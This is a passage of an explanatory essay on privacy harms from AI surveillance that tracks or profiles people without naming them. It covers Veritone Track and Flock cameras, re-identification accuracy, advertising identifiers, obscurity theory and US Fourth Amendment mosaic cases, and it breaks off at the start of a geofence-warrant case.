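# Aggregation harms from AI systems that never identify anyone individually

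## How can an AI system follow or profile people without knowing who they are?

Aggregation harms come from combining pieces of information that reveal more together than they do separately. An onlooker learns almost nothing from seeing a stranger once at a bus stop, but two months of sightings reveal where the stranger works and sleeps, and probably a fair amount about their health and friendships. AI software can now follow someone through thousands of hours of video, or sort people by what they seem likely to do, without ever using their names. It can do this with records that look harmless to makers of surveillance software and many lawmakers, who have tended to treat the name as the thing that needs protecting.

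Police in the United States already use software called Track, sold by the video-analytics company Veritone, to follow people across video footage without using their faces. An investigator picks out a person in one piece of footage, and the software looks for similar people in the rest. According to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition bans* (2025), users can search by body size, gender, hair colour and style, shoes, clothing and accessories. Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, described the idea behind Track as "if we're not allowed to track people's faces, how do we assist". The footage can come from body cameras, drones, public YouTube videos or clips that residents send in from their doorbells and phones, and Track arranges the matches into a timeline across locations. The magazine reported 400 customers, including state and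 local police departments and universities. US attorneys at the Department of Justice began using Track in criminal investigations in August 2024.

### What software can do without a name

Suppose a detective has a clip of someone in a green parka breaking a shop window. *Identification* means tying data to a particular person's civil identity, such as a name or an address, which the detective cannot do yet. *Singling out* means distinguishing one person from everyone else in the data, so that they can be treated differently, without knowing who they are. The parka is enough for this, since an officer at the next station can use it to stop the right passenger and let the others go by. *Tracking* means linking several observations to the same person over time, named or not, as Track's timeline does.

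*Profiling* means assigning traits or scores to a person from their behaviour. Veritone advertises timelines that give investigators insight into a person's "activities and associations", which goes beyond tracking someone by their clothing. Flock Safety, which runs a large American network of roadside cameras, provides a cruder example. In *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches*, Corvin (2026) reviewed 1,200 logs and reported that police had used "loitering" labels to pull footage of people in cars and on foot. An officer who calls someone a loiterer is inferring their character or intentions from their standing or parking somewhere for a while, and can do this without knowing their name.

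*Population-level inference* means learning a pattern about a group that can then be applied to any member. It differs from the other operations because it can reach people whose data was never collected. If a company learns from a million journeys that a certain rhythm of motorway trips often goes with drug dealing, it can apply that pattern to a driver who bought a first car this morning, even though none of that driver's data was used to find it.

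Journalists and vendors often say "identify" when they mean singling out or tracking. The Marshall Project (2025), for instance, wrote that Track can "identify" people by their build and clothes. Strictly speaking, Track singles people out and tracks them, and any identification happens elsewhere.

### From a picture to a path

The underlying task is recognising that images from different cameras show the same unnamed person or vehicle. Engineers call this "person re-identification", but privacy researchers use "re-identification" for tracing data stripped of names back to the person it describes, which this software does not do. *Cross-camera matching* is a clearer term. The matching takes four steps.

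The software first has to find the people, so a detection program cuts a rectangle around each human figure in the frames. Balasubramanian (2026) takes this step as given in *Person Re-ID in 2025*, a comparison of eleven matching models, but it causes problems in practice. One standard test set, CUHK03, has both hand-drawn and automatically drawn rectangles. The automatic ones make matching harder because they may cut off someone's legs or include half of a passer-by.

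Next, a neural network turns each rectangle into a list of numbers, typically several hundred, called an *embedding*. The network has learned to produce more similar lists for pictures of the same person than for pictures of different people. No single number stands for a feature such as a green coat.

The third step compares the lists. Call the picture of the parka *I*, a picture from the collection *G*, the network *f* and a measure of distance *d*. The similarity score is then

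s(I, G) = 1 − d(f(I), f(G))

The software computes this score for every picture in the collection and ranks the pictures from most to least similar. Because the ranking doesn't determine which pictures are matches, someone has to decide, either by setting a threshold in advance or by looking at the top candidates and choosing among them.

In the last step, the software sorts the accepted matches by time. Each match includes the camera and the time, so the sorted matches form a path, such as the ticket hall at 17:02, the platform at 17:06, and a street two stops away at 17:31. The first three steps produce only a set of similar-looking pictures. Investigators learn something new from the path that the software makes by combining them.

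Training the network takes labelled examples. In one common method, Balasubramanian explains, the network sees three pictures at a time: an anchor *a*, another picture *p* of the same person, and a picture *n* of someone else. It pays a penalty of

max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + α)

where α is a safety margin. Say the two pictures of the same person lie 0.4 apart, the stranger lies 0.5 away and the margin is 0.3. The penalty is 0.2, and training nudges the network to pull the matching pair together and push the stranger off. Once the stranger lies 0.7 away or more, the penalty is zero. The labels in all this are arbitrary numbers. Person 17 is whoever appears in the pictures marked 17, and the network would learn exactly as well if the researchers had never met any of the people or had burned the list of names.

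Queen Mary University of London, whose spin-off Vision Semantics developed the technology that Veritone bought in 2022, describes person re-identification as working without faces "or any other physical characteristics". That is hard to reconcile with the search menu in Veritone's Track, which offers body size, gender and hair. Veritone's public-sector manager, Jon Gacek, also listed height among the attributes in an interview for StateScoop's *New vehicle and people tracking software doesn't need biometrics or license plates*. The Marshall Project wrote that police cannot use the algorithm to track people by skin colour. Track has no search option for it, but a Veritone spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that skin tone is one of the attributes the algorithm uses to tell people apart, so the restriction applies to officers' searches and not to the matching itself.

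### How accurate is it?

Researchers report two figures. *Rank-1 accuracy* is the share of searches in which the first picture listed shows the right person. *Mean average precision*, or mAP, also reflects how high the other correct pictures rank. If a collection holds two pictures of the parka and the software ranks them first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at the first hit and 2/4 at the second, so the average precision for that search is 75%. The same search counts as a complete success on rank-1. Rank-1 is the relevant figure for someone who needs only one lead, while mAP is more useful for tracing a person's whole path.

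The software does very well on the field's most popular test, Market-1501, which contains about 32,700 pictures of 1,501 people taken by six cameras on a university campus in Beijing. The system in *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reaches 96.5% rank-1 and 92.5% mAP on it. There is little room for improvement, since a competing method that *ANFI* (2026) uses for comparison already scores 95.5% rank-1. MSMT17 is a harder set, with 4,101 people and fifteen cameras, indoors and outdoors, in different weather. *Thinking Before Matching* reports 86.8% rank-1 on it.

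*ANFI* describes a method that, like several earlier ones, uses information from similar pictures in the collection to judge each picture. It improves mAP by 2.2 points on Market-1501 and by 10.5 points on MSMT17 over one strong method that judges each picture alone. The gain is largest where the pictures are worst, which suggests that a lot of mediocre footage can partly make up for a lack of good footage.

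Matching people across cameras can be done on inexpensive hardware. *A Generative AI Integrated Multimodal Framework for Low-Latency Multi-Camera Person Re-Identification* (2026) describes a system that its developers ran on a laptop's graphics chip.

Matching models perform worse on the street than on benchmarks. Balasubramanian tested CLIP-ReID, a strong matching model trained on MSMT17, on pictures from places that were not in its training data.

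| Test set | What the pictures are like | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| MSMT17 | The same cameras as in training | 66% |
| Market-1501 | Unfamiliar campus cameras, clear views | 51% |
| GRID | Underground station, low resolution, poor light | 39% |
| IUSReID | People partly hidden, drastic changes of lighting | 14% |
| CelebReID | Press and street photographs, varied outfits | 8% |

The rows below the first describe the situation of any police force that buys a matching tool, unless the supplier has trained the model on that force's own cameras.

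Changes of clothing are the other big weakness, because the method relies on clothing. On PRCC, a test set in which people change clothes between cameras, *Thinking Before Matching* gets the best mAP of the methods it compares, but that is only 46.2%, half its score on Market-1501. Lighting also causes errors. The same paper shows a conventional model ranking the dark silhouette of a different person, on a bicycle, as its top match. *Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking* (2026) notes that appearance remains ambiguous across cameras despite better visual scores. Engineers therefore add evidence about time and place. For example, two similar parkas seen ten kilometres apart within the same minute cannot be the same parka.

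Errors also pile up along a path. If the software always accepts the top match, and each match is right as often as the rank-1 score, the chance that five matches in a row are all correct is roughly 84% at the Market-1501 score (0.965⁵) and 49% at the MSMT17 score (0.868⁵). An investigator who checks each candidate by eye will do better. But the benchmarks are easier than real searches because every person searched for is in the collection. In a city, the person in the parka may have gone home on foot without passing a camera, and the software will still return a top match. The Market-1501 collection is also small, with 750 people, while Gacek says Veritone processes "millions and millions of hours" of content every quarter.

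These scores come from research models that do the same job as Track, not from Track itself. Together they indicate fairly clearly that a system can readily follow an unnamed person for an afternoon if the cameras are decent and a human checks the results. Following someone for weeks is much less reliable, and Balasubramanian lists long-term tracking and changes of clothes among the unsolved problems. But Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), reasonably pointed out to MIT Technology Review that plenty of people wear the same boots, coat and backpack all winter, and "their profile is going to be the same day after day".

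### Cars

A car is easier to follow from day to day than a person recognised by their clothes, because its licence plate stays the same. Flock is best known for cameras that read licence plates, and TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* puts the number of its devices across the United States at about 120,000. A plate number stands in for the owner's name, which anyone with access to the vehicle register can look up. To everyone else, the sightings are *pseudonymous data*, in which codes replace names but one person's records stay linked.

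Police can also track a car without reading its plate. Wired reporters, whose work TechRadar describes, rebuilt part of Flock's interface from the code that the company delivers to officers' browsers. They found tools for searching by a vehicle's type, colour and features, such as a roof rack, a bumper sticker or a dented door. A silver hatchback with a roof rack and a crumpled left wing may well be the only one in town, and an officer can then follow it from camera to camera even if its plate is missing or swapped. When Veritone added vehicles to Track in 2024, also without plate reading, Gacek told StateScoop that police had been waiting for it because criminals often remove or change their plates. The update drew less attention than the lawsuit over Flock's cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, which Biometric Update's *Veritone Track updated to include AI-assisted vehicle tracking at scale* also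 mentions.

Flock has extended its camera searches from cars to people. Its FreeForm function lets officers type a description in ordinary words, and *Surprise, Surprise* (Chemello, 2026) reported that it finds people as well as vehicles. It needs a video camera, so it does not work on Flock's familiar plate readers. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that police had used it at least hundreds of times to look for specific people, with queries such as "person on skateboard" and "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some queries went out to many hundreds of cameras at once. Some gave the target's race, the one attribute that Veritone keeps off its search menu, or signs of political affiliation. In August 2025 Flock also announced a tool for searching its images and records in plain language. Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds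 AI to Police Tech* (2025) reported that the tool brings up a few dozen relevant images in a few seconds.

The ACLU reported in July 2025 that Flock had begun using AI to notify police of movement patterns that look suspicious. An officer using Track starts from an incident and looks for a person, whereas the alert software analyzes everybody's movements and flags a car without an incident or a request from an officer. Outsiders cannot tell whether Flock learns its suspicious patterns from past journeys or uses rules that somebody wrote. The ACLU objects that the public knows neither how the algorithm works nor how often it errs.

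### Phones

Camera systems have to guess whether two sightings are of the same person, but phones remove that guesswork. Apple's and Google's operating systems give each phone an *advertising identifier*, a long string of letters and digits that apps can read and pass on to advertising companies. It contains no name and is meant to let advertisers recognise the same device again, so that a person who looked at tents in one app can see an advertisement for tents in another.

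If a weather app and a game on one phone both send location readings to the same company with the phone's advertising identifier attached, the company can combine them into a timeline that shows a flat at night, an office by day and a clinic on alternate Tuesdays. The identifiers match exactly, and the match doesn't depend on what the owner is wearing. The link breaks if the owner resets the identifier or turns it off, and since 2021 Apple has required apps to ask permission before using it. Cookies, the small files websites use to recognise returning visitors, are an older equivalent in browsers.

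The same data can be used for profiling and population-level inference. A company is profiling when it labels a phone "expectant parent" because of the shops the phone has been in. If it then uses all the phones in that category to work out what expectant parents tend to do a month before they visit such a shop, it has made a population-level inference, which it can apply to a phone first used last week. The advertiser doesn't need a name for any of this, because the phone's identifier reaches the right screen more reliably than a name, which many people can share.

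### What the sellers promise and what the ACLU objects to

Veritone's *A better way to track persons and vehicles of interest* advertises Track for finding suspects, missing people and victims of trafficking, all "without using biometric data". The company stresses speed, because investigators regard the first 48 hours of a missing-person case as critical. Gacek argues that footage goes to waste. He recalled a police chief at a large university who had access to 3,000 cameras and no practical way to watch them, and asked "what human is going to watch it all?" Steelberg hopes the tool will exonerate people as often as it catches them. Queen Mary University of London credits Vision Semantics' technology with helping to solve a $32 million theft in the United States and a murder in Australia. Those examples come from an interested party and include no count of the searches that led nowhere or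 to the wrong person. Still, the uses are real, and a frightened family might understandably want this software.

Gacek calls Track a "culling tool" that cuts a mass of video down to the parts worth watching, rather than a general surveillance system. Intel's *AI-Driven Video Analysis for Investigative Workflows* (2026), a brief that promotes Track, likewise describes it as working on recorded video and supporting human decisions without automatically identifying anyone. But in a marketing text on vehicle tracking, Veritone suggests Track for "near real-time surveillance during public gatherings or protests". Much of the disagreement with the ACLU is over how long a tool built to find a suspect in recorded footage will go without being used to watch demonstrations as they happen.

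Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, told MIT Technology Review that Track was the first product he had seen that made it feasible to track particular people on a broad scale. He called it "potentially authoritarian" but granted that it would help solve certain crimes. He worries about overuse, especially by federal agencies that were already monitoring immigrants and activists. In the slightly earlier *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, Stanley (2025) asks readers to imagine officers on every block and in every shop around the clock, noting what everyone does and wears. Few people would accept that from human officers, whether or not the officers knew their names.

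Wessler goes further, arguing that Track doesn't merely speed up old work but creates "a capability that no cop ever had before". He seems about half right. A patient detective could always follow a green parka through ten tapes, and Track does the same thing faster. But no police force could have searched 3,000 cameras for every parka that interested it, so past some point the added speed allows tracking that would not have happened before. The ACLU's objection to Flock begins at an earlier stage. It argues that police should not store records of people's movements at all, let alone run an algorithm over them that throws suspicion on drivers whose trips happen to fit a pattern.

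### Does the harm wait for a name?

Veritone describes Track as "non-PII tracking" (PII is personally identifiable information) and presents this as the way to comply with privacy laws. Most privacy laws that apply to facial recognition concern faces and other biometric data. Veritone's position depends on the idea that privacy is harmed only by exposing who somebody is. On that view, tracking a person's path without their name exposes nobody, and the safeguards belong at the point when an investigator adds the name.

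Critics have two answers. One is that the name is easy to find. Veritone itself recommends that investigators first follow a person with Track and then run its face recognition product, IDentify, against arrest records. According to leaked audio described in 404 Media's *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool*, Flock wanted police to be able to "jump from LPR to person" (LPR means licence plate reader) using data brokers and breached data. Sometimes police already know who they are looking for. Gacek said of police trying out Track on riot footage that "they generally know who they are" and only needed to find them. This answer accepts Veritone's idea of harm but disputes how easily, how often and how cheaply a nameless path can be linked to a name.

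The other answer is that the harm lies in what others can do to a person once they can pick that person out and predict them, even if nobody ever links a path to a name. An officer can stop the passenger in the green parka, question them and search their bag without learning their name. A shop can turn a customer away because software has matched their coat to last week's theft, and a wrong match harms the customer whether or not the shop knows who they are. People who expect to be followed may stay home from a protest, and knowing that their file is labelled with a number may not reassure them much. On this view, a rule that applies only once somebody attaches a name applies too late.

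## Why does combining accessible facts change anything?

Every picture of the passenger in the green parka shows something anyone on the platform could have seen. Software that joins the pictures into a path reveals nothing the passenger had hidden, so a sceptic can fairly ask what the passenger has lost. American judges faced a similar question about criminal records, and lawyers still cite the U.S. Supreme Court's answer in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989).

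### The FBI's rap sheets

A rap sheet is the FBI's summary of someone's criminal history. It lists their date of birth, physical description, arrests, charges, convictions and time in prison. By 1989 the FBI held rap sheets on more than 24 million people, and it normally kept each one until its subject turned 80. Some were incomplete or wrong, and some included entries about other people with similar names.

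A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for the rap sheets of four members of the Medico family. Pennsylvania's crime commission had described the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organised crime figures, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The Reporters Committee dates their lawsuit to 1979, ten years before it ended. The FBI released three of the files after their subjects died. It said it had no record of financial crimes by the fourth man, Charles Medico, and would neither confirm nor deny that it had anything else on him.

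The journalists argued that Medico had almost no privacy left to protect. Arrests, convictions and sentences are public events, and courts usually keep open records of them, so anyone willing to visit the right courthouses could have rebuilt the sheet. The appeals court largely accepted this, but all nine Supreme Court justices sided with the FBI, and the majority called the journalists' view a "cramped notion of personal privacy".

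Justice John Paul Stevens saw a "vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses and police stations might turn up and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". He reasoned that nearly every fact about a person is known to somebody, so privacy has to depend partly on how far a fact has spread. The government had spent money to collect and index criminal records, which would have been unnecessary if they were freely available. And 47 states restricted access to criminal-history summaries even though the individual events in them were public. Stevens also gave weight to forgetting, because a computer keeps information that people would otherwise have forgotten long before the subject turned 80.

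The government called what Medico stood to lose *practical obscurity*, the protection information has when finding and combining it takes effort, even if it is technically public. The journalists already knew who Medico was, so identification was not in dispute. They wanted the compilation, and the Court found a privacy interest in the compilation itself. That makes the case useful for thinking about nameless data, though it is a narrow precedent. The justices were interpreting one exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, and they said that privacy under the Constitution was a separate matter. Their ruling kept the file from the public, but the FBI could still search it.

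### From compilation to search cost

Privacy scholar Daniel Solove's *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, from the mid-2000s, treats aggregation as a privacy problem separate from watching people or revealing their secrets. He argues that people give out facts one at a time and do not expect the picture those facts form together. That picture can also mislead, as when an employer sees an arrest on a rap sheet but does not learn that the police had the wrong man.

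Hartzog argues in *What is Privacy?* that Solove's larger contribution was to stop looking for a single thing that all privacy problems share. If privacy meant only secrecy, combining public facts could never violate it. Solove also thought that Kafka's *The Trial*, in which an incomprehensible bureaucracy decides a man's fate, described modern data processing better than Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. On this view, the harm comes from the decisions that others make using a person's file, as critics of nameless tracking also argue.

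Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, has worked with several co-authors on the other half of the problem, the effort of the person who goes looking. Hartzog and Stutzman (2013), in *The Case for Online Obscurity*, call information obscure if it lacks one or more of the things that people need in order to find or understand it. They list four:

- search visibility, meaning that a search will bring the information up
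- unprotected access, meaning that no password or privacy setting blocks it
- identification, meaning that a reader can tell whom it concerns
- clarity, meaning that an outsider can make sense of it

An invitation-only blog that search engines cannot see is close to completely obscure. A public Twitter account with only a first name and a blurry photograph is much less obscure, but most readers still won't know who writes it. That anonymity now offers less protection, since researchers showed in 2026 that language models can identify people behind online pseudonyms.

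On this account, a missing name is one of four protections, and a company that promises to leave out names has not promised to preserve the other three. Footage of a person on a skateboard may have sat on a police recorder for weeks, open to any officer willing to watch it all. When Flock let officers type "person on skateboard" and see the matches, it gave the footage search visibility, which made the skateboarder far less obscure even though they remained unnamed.

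Courts have applied the idea unevenly. Hartzog and Stutzman describe a New Jersey case, *Burnett v. County of Bergen*, in which a company wanted property records in bulk for a searchable database. The court ordered social security numbers removed from the records, although anyone could already read them at the clerk's office. But a federal court in Puerto Rico held that a photograph placed on a website was accessible to the public, no matter what the owner had done to protect it.

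*Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (Hartzog and Selinger, 2015) argues that most disputes over government surveillance concern how easily officials can get information, and that few people want to make it impossible. When information takes effort to find, only people who think it worth the effort will look for it. Hartzog and Selinger concede that this only makes the information less likely to be found, and that a determined searcher will get through.

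### What it costs to follow a car

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates the cost of tracking a suspect, using *United States v. Jones*, a Supreme Court case in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. An FBI agent cost about $131,000 a year for 2,600 working hours, or about $50 an hour. Following a car through a city unnoticed takes about five cars with an agent in each. The five agents cost $250 an hour and each car costs $5 an hour to run, for a total of $275 an hour.

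Two agents need an hour to fit a GPS device and another hour to remove it, which costs $200 in total. The only other cost is a $40 monthly service fee, which is the same however long the device stays on that month. The phone costs are based on the prices that carriers charged police for location data in 2009.

| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
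|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars, covertly | $275.00 | $275.00 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $113.33 | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $10.00 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone, through T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone, through Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

Following someone for 28 days with five cars costs 770 times as much as using a GPS device. A beeper costs much less than five cars, but two agents still have to sit in a car the whole time. Bankston and Soltani suggest that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. They also point out that the FBI had 3,000 GPS trackers in use when *Jones* was decided. Following that many people by car would have taken 15,000 agents, but the bureau had 13,785.

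Their estimates cover the cost of obtaining the locations but not the cost of reviewing the data, which is where AI saves the most. The university police chief with 3,000 cameras collects 72,000 hours of video a day. At $50 an hour, paying people to watch it all at normal speed would cost $3.6 million a day. Guards earn less than FBI agents and can watch several screens at once, but even a tenth of that is $360,000 a day, or $5 for each hour of video.

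To meet the tenfold rule against the cheaper figure, software would have to watch video for 50 cents an hour. Cross-camera matching can run on a laptop, and a $2,000 laptop running around the clock for three years costs roughly ten cents an hour, including electricity, so it would meet the rule even if it handled only one camera. A police force would also pay for a licence and for someone to check the matches, so the real saving is uncertain. Still, the software looks very likely to pass by a wide margin, because the main expense was paying a person to watch.

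The cost per target also falls as targets are added. A detective can follow only one car at a time, whereas software that scans every journey for suspicious patterns can add another driver for almost nothing. Bankston and Soltani conclude that any technology for mass location tracking would trigger their rule.

### Does obscurity protect the wrong people?

The effort of gathering facts about people protects the guilty as well as the innocent, and it can protect the powerful from the public. In *The Mythical Right to Obscurity*, the law scholar Heidi Reamer Anderson defends the old rule that nobody has privacy in public. She starts with people who were arrested under state wiretapping laws after filming police misconduct and putting the videos online. If people can claim privacy for what they do in public, a violent officer can claim it too.

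The Supreme Court partly answered this in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. It held that the Freedom of Information Act exists to show citizens what their government is doing, and that a private person's criminal history rarely serves that purpose. On that reasoning, an officer on duty has a much weaker claim to privacy than the passenger in the parka. But this distinction does not always give sensible results. According to Vile (2009), Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the outcome but doubted the majority's blanket rule for rap sheets. He gave the example of a candidate for Congress with a conviction for tax fraud, whose record voters might well need to see.

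Hartzog and Selinger would keep surveillance of ordinary criminals "hard but possible". Detectives could still follow a suspect if the case justified the expense or if a judge approved. The legal scholar William Simon, in *Rethinking Privacy*, describes slippery-slope arguments against surveillance as part of a "paranoid style". One of his targets is Solove, who argues that even surveillance aimed only at crime will harm innocent people through mistakes and lead to heavy enforcement of trivial laws, since everyone breaks some law sometimes. Simon is right that a feared next step needs evidence. There is some evidence for the concern about trivial offences, because police have already searched Flock's cameras for people "loitering".

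### Does it lock up useful records?

Journalists have a more practical complaint. Hartzog and Stutzman quote Martin Halstuk and Charles Davis, who dismissed practical obscurity as a judicial invention "aimed at ill-defined concerns", and Jane Kirtley, who argued that moving a record from paper to a computer should not change its public nature. Kirtley is right about a single document, since a scanned conviction contains the same information as the paper one. But someone can now pull up every document about one person in a few seconds, which is what the New Jersey court objected to.

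Some valuable research needs records in bulk, though. A newspaper that wants to know whether a county's judges sentence Black defendants more harshly has to compare thousands of cases, and a rule that sends its reporters from courthouse to courthouse may make the story impractical. Such a rule also burdens poor organisations more than rich ones. The New Jersey remedy was better targeted, since it removed the numbers most useful for fraud. A court could also remove names, which would protect defendants if nobody could restore them and still let the newspaper make its comparison.

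### How much friction is enough?

Obscurity comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how much of it the law should preserve. The tenfold rule is one answer, though Bankston and Soltani admit that the number is "somewhat arbitrary". A worse problem is that the rule compares each technique with the previous generation of technology. Three successive improvements, each cutting the cost of tracking to a quarter, would make it 64 times cheaper without any of them breaking the rule. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) describes a similar problem among lawmakers, who tend to act on large invasions ("chops") and overlook the small ones ("nicks") from doorbell cameras, smart glasses and watches.

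Time limits would avoid the problem of shifting prices. Hartzog and Selinger cite a proposal by the law professor Christopher Slobogin for surveillance of a particular person in public. Police could watch for up to 20 minutes in total if they believed in good faith that it served a legitimate purpose. Between 20 minutes and 48 hours they would need reasonable suspicion and a court order, and beyond that probable cause and a warrant, with exceptions for emergencies. These limits are arbitrary too, as speed limits are, but an officer can apply them without economic analysis. *Unilateral Invasions of Privacy* offers a third approach, in which the law brings the watcher's own costs closer to the costs that the watching imposes on society. In principle this would create the right amount of friction, but it requires estimating the harm in money, which is difficult.

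Recent proposals for a legal right to obscurity mostly avoid choosing a single threshold. One would let stalking victims make a single request that obliges data brokers, the companies that compile and sell personal records, to find their details and keep removing them. These victims need obscurity for their physical safety, since a broker can sell a stalker a victim's new address for very little. Other scholars would ban facial recognition outright because they expect people to get used to any permitted use and then accept worse ones. A ban would automatically cover people whom nobody has named, but a person has to say who they are to ask a broker for deletion, and the passenger in the green parka would first have to find out that the path exists.

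## When have courts treated accumulated data as an intrusion?

The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution bans unreasonable searches, so police need a judge's warrant for most searches. If a police action does not count as a search, the amendment does not apply, and police need neither a warrant nor any suspicion. The passenger in the green parka has a constitutional complaint only if collecting the pictures, or joining them into a path, is a search.

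In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Two later doctrines excluded most of the data a person leaves behind from that definition. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers used a radio beeper to follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin, and the Court held that a driver on public roads cannot reasonably expect privacy in a journey that anyone could watch. The *third-party doctrine*, which comes from two 1970s cases about bank records and dialled phone numbers, holds that people who give information to a company accept the risk that the company will pass it to the police. Together, these doctrines would let officers compile years of anyone's movements without asking a judge. In several rulings, most recently the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026),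 judges have refused to extend the doctrines that far.

### From state secrets to a suspect's Jeep

The mosaic theory began as a government argument for secrecy. In the 1970s and 1980s, officials persuaded judges that agencies should withhold information that looked harmless in pieces, because foreign spies could combine the pieces into something dangerous. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington used the same reasoning against the police.

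Officers had fixed a GPS device to a Jeep used by Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner they suspected of dealing cocaine, and had recorded its position for 28 days. Under *Knotts*, tracking a single trip was not a search, because anyone could have watched it. Judge Douglas Ginsburg answered that the chance of the same stranger seeing every trip was practically zero. He added that the month of trips revealed more than each trip did separately. An observer learns little from a woman's visit to a gynaecologist, but can infer more if she visits a baby shop a few weeks later. From enough journeys, an observer can work out whether someone drinks heavily, goes to church every week or is cheating on a spouse. The court held that tracking the Jeep for all 28 days was a search.

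The Supreme Court also ruled for Jones, in *United States v. Jones* (2012), but the five-justice majority relied on the trespass involved in attaching the device, which doesn't help someone whom police follow by camera. Five justices, including one from that majority, wrote or joined separate opinions that treated long-term tracking as a search in itself. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, reasoned that following a car for weeks used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", so people could reasonably expect that police would not do it. This is the same idea as practical obscurity. Alito thought the police had surely crossed the line before the fourth week, but he declined to say when. Justice Sonia Sotomayor focused on what the journeys reveal, and thought even a short period of monitoring could expose someone's politics, religion and sex life.

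### Seven days of phone location

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court adopted some of Alito's reasoning and some of Sotomayor's. Police investigating robberies of Radio Shack shops had obtained Timothy Carpenter's phone records from two wireless carriers without a warrant. Each record showed which mast his phone had connected to, which placed him within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The records averaged 101 a day.

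In Carpenter v. United States, Chief Justice John Roberts held that police conducted a search when they obtained Carpenter's location records from his phone company. Unlike a car, a phone goes with its owner into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Phone companies keep these records on everybody, so police can trace a person's past movements even if they did not suspect that person at the time. The government argued that the records were too imprecise to show what Carpenter was doing and that officers had to infer the rest. Roberts rejected this argument because relying on inference does not exempt police from the Fourth Amendment.

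He also declined to apply the third-party doctrine. He reasoned that phone location is far more revealing than a list of dialled numbers, and that users do not "share" it in any ordinary sense because carrying a phone is close to compulsory. But he limited the ruling to seven days or more and left shorter periods open. The seven-day figure came from the order to one of the two carriers, which covered seven days but produced only two days of records.

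### Kerr's objections

The law professor Orin Kerr had already criticized the theory in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). He pointed out that judges normally ask whether each step of an investigation was a search. Under the mosaic theory, each observation is lawful when an officer makes it, but the observations together become a search at some later moment that nobody can identify.

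He then asked how judges would apply such a rule. They would have to choose which data count. GPS readings would, but it is less clear whether street-camera footage, a card payment at a petrol station, or a detective's surveillance notes would. They would have to choose a length of time, and perhaps a different one for kidnapping than for burglary, since Alito had written only about "most offenses". And they would have to decide how to combine separate periods of surveillance. If city police watch someone for ten days and federal agents independently watch for another ten, a court could see one mosaic of twenty days or two periods that are each too short to matter. It is also unclear whether the search happens when officers collect the data or only when somebody analyses them, which matters a good deal once a program that costs almost nothing to run can do the analysis.

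Kerr recommended that courts drop the mosaic theory and let legislatures set numerical limits. Vagueness alone is a weak objection to the theory, since judges routinely apply standards such as "probable cause," which has no set percentage. But a detective on the sixth day of an investigation needs to know whether to stop, and the Court in *Carpenter* gave a figure of seven days without explaining why it should not be five. The dissenters called the cutoff arbitrary.

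### Dots over Baltimore

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia and Maryland, extended *Carpenter* furthest in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). For six months in 2020, a contractor flew planes over Baltimore in daylight for up to about twelve hours a day, weather permitting. Their cameras photographed about 32 square miles every second, covering around 90% of the city. Each person appeared as about one pixel, so the images couldn't show faces, clothes, licence plates or whether someone was a man or a woman.

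The contractor kept the pictures for 45 days. When police reported a shooting or another serious crime, analysts found the dots near the scene and traced each one back to where it had come from and forward to where it went. If a dot passed a street camera or a plate reader, the analysts could compare the two records and get a street-level picture or a plate number.

The city argued that the dots were anonymous and that the tracks were short, because the planes landed at night and analysts could not be sure that a dot they saw on Tuesday was the one they had followed on Monday. The trial judge and a three-judge appeal panel ruled against the community activists on this basis, but the full appeal court reversed by eight votes to seven.

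Chief Judge Roger Gregory reasoned that police could deduce who people were from their movements. Most people leave home in the morning and return in the evening, so a dot that leaves a house at eight probably belongs to someone who lives there. Movements are so habitual that a few points are usually enough to identify a person, and police had other records to compare them with. Gregory conceded that many tracks lasted only a few hours, but the analysts had a month and a half of daytime data, and *Carpenter*'s records had gaps too. Police could learn things from the combined data that they could not learn from any single trip. The court therefore held that accessing the data was a search, and its holding did not depend on whether anyone had yet attached a name to the data.

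This is the closest any American appeals court has come to the question of nameless tracking, but Gregory relied heavily on how easily police could find out who a dot was. If the city had shown that nobody could ever do so, the opinion would offer the people on the ground much less, perhaps only the argument that officers could see a dot's habits. The court ruled by a single vote, after Baltimore had already ended the flights. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson dissented, objecting that his colleagues were taking a tool away from a city with more than 300 murders a year.

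### Two hours near a credit union

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witness accounts and camera footage showed him coming from the corner of a church next door, apparently talking on a phone, but police learned nothing more. They obtained a *geofence warrant*, which required Google to say which phones had been within 150 metres of the building.

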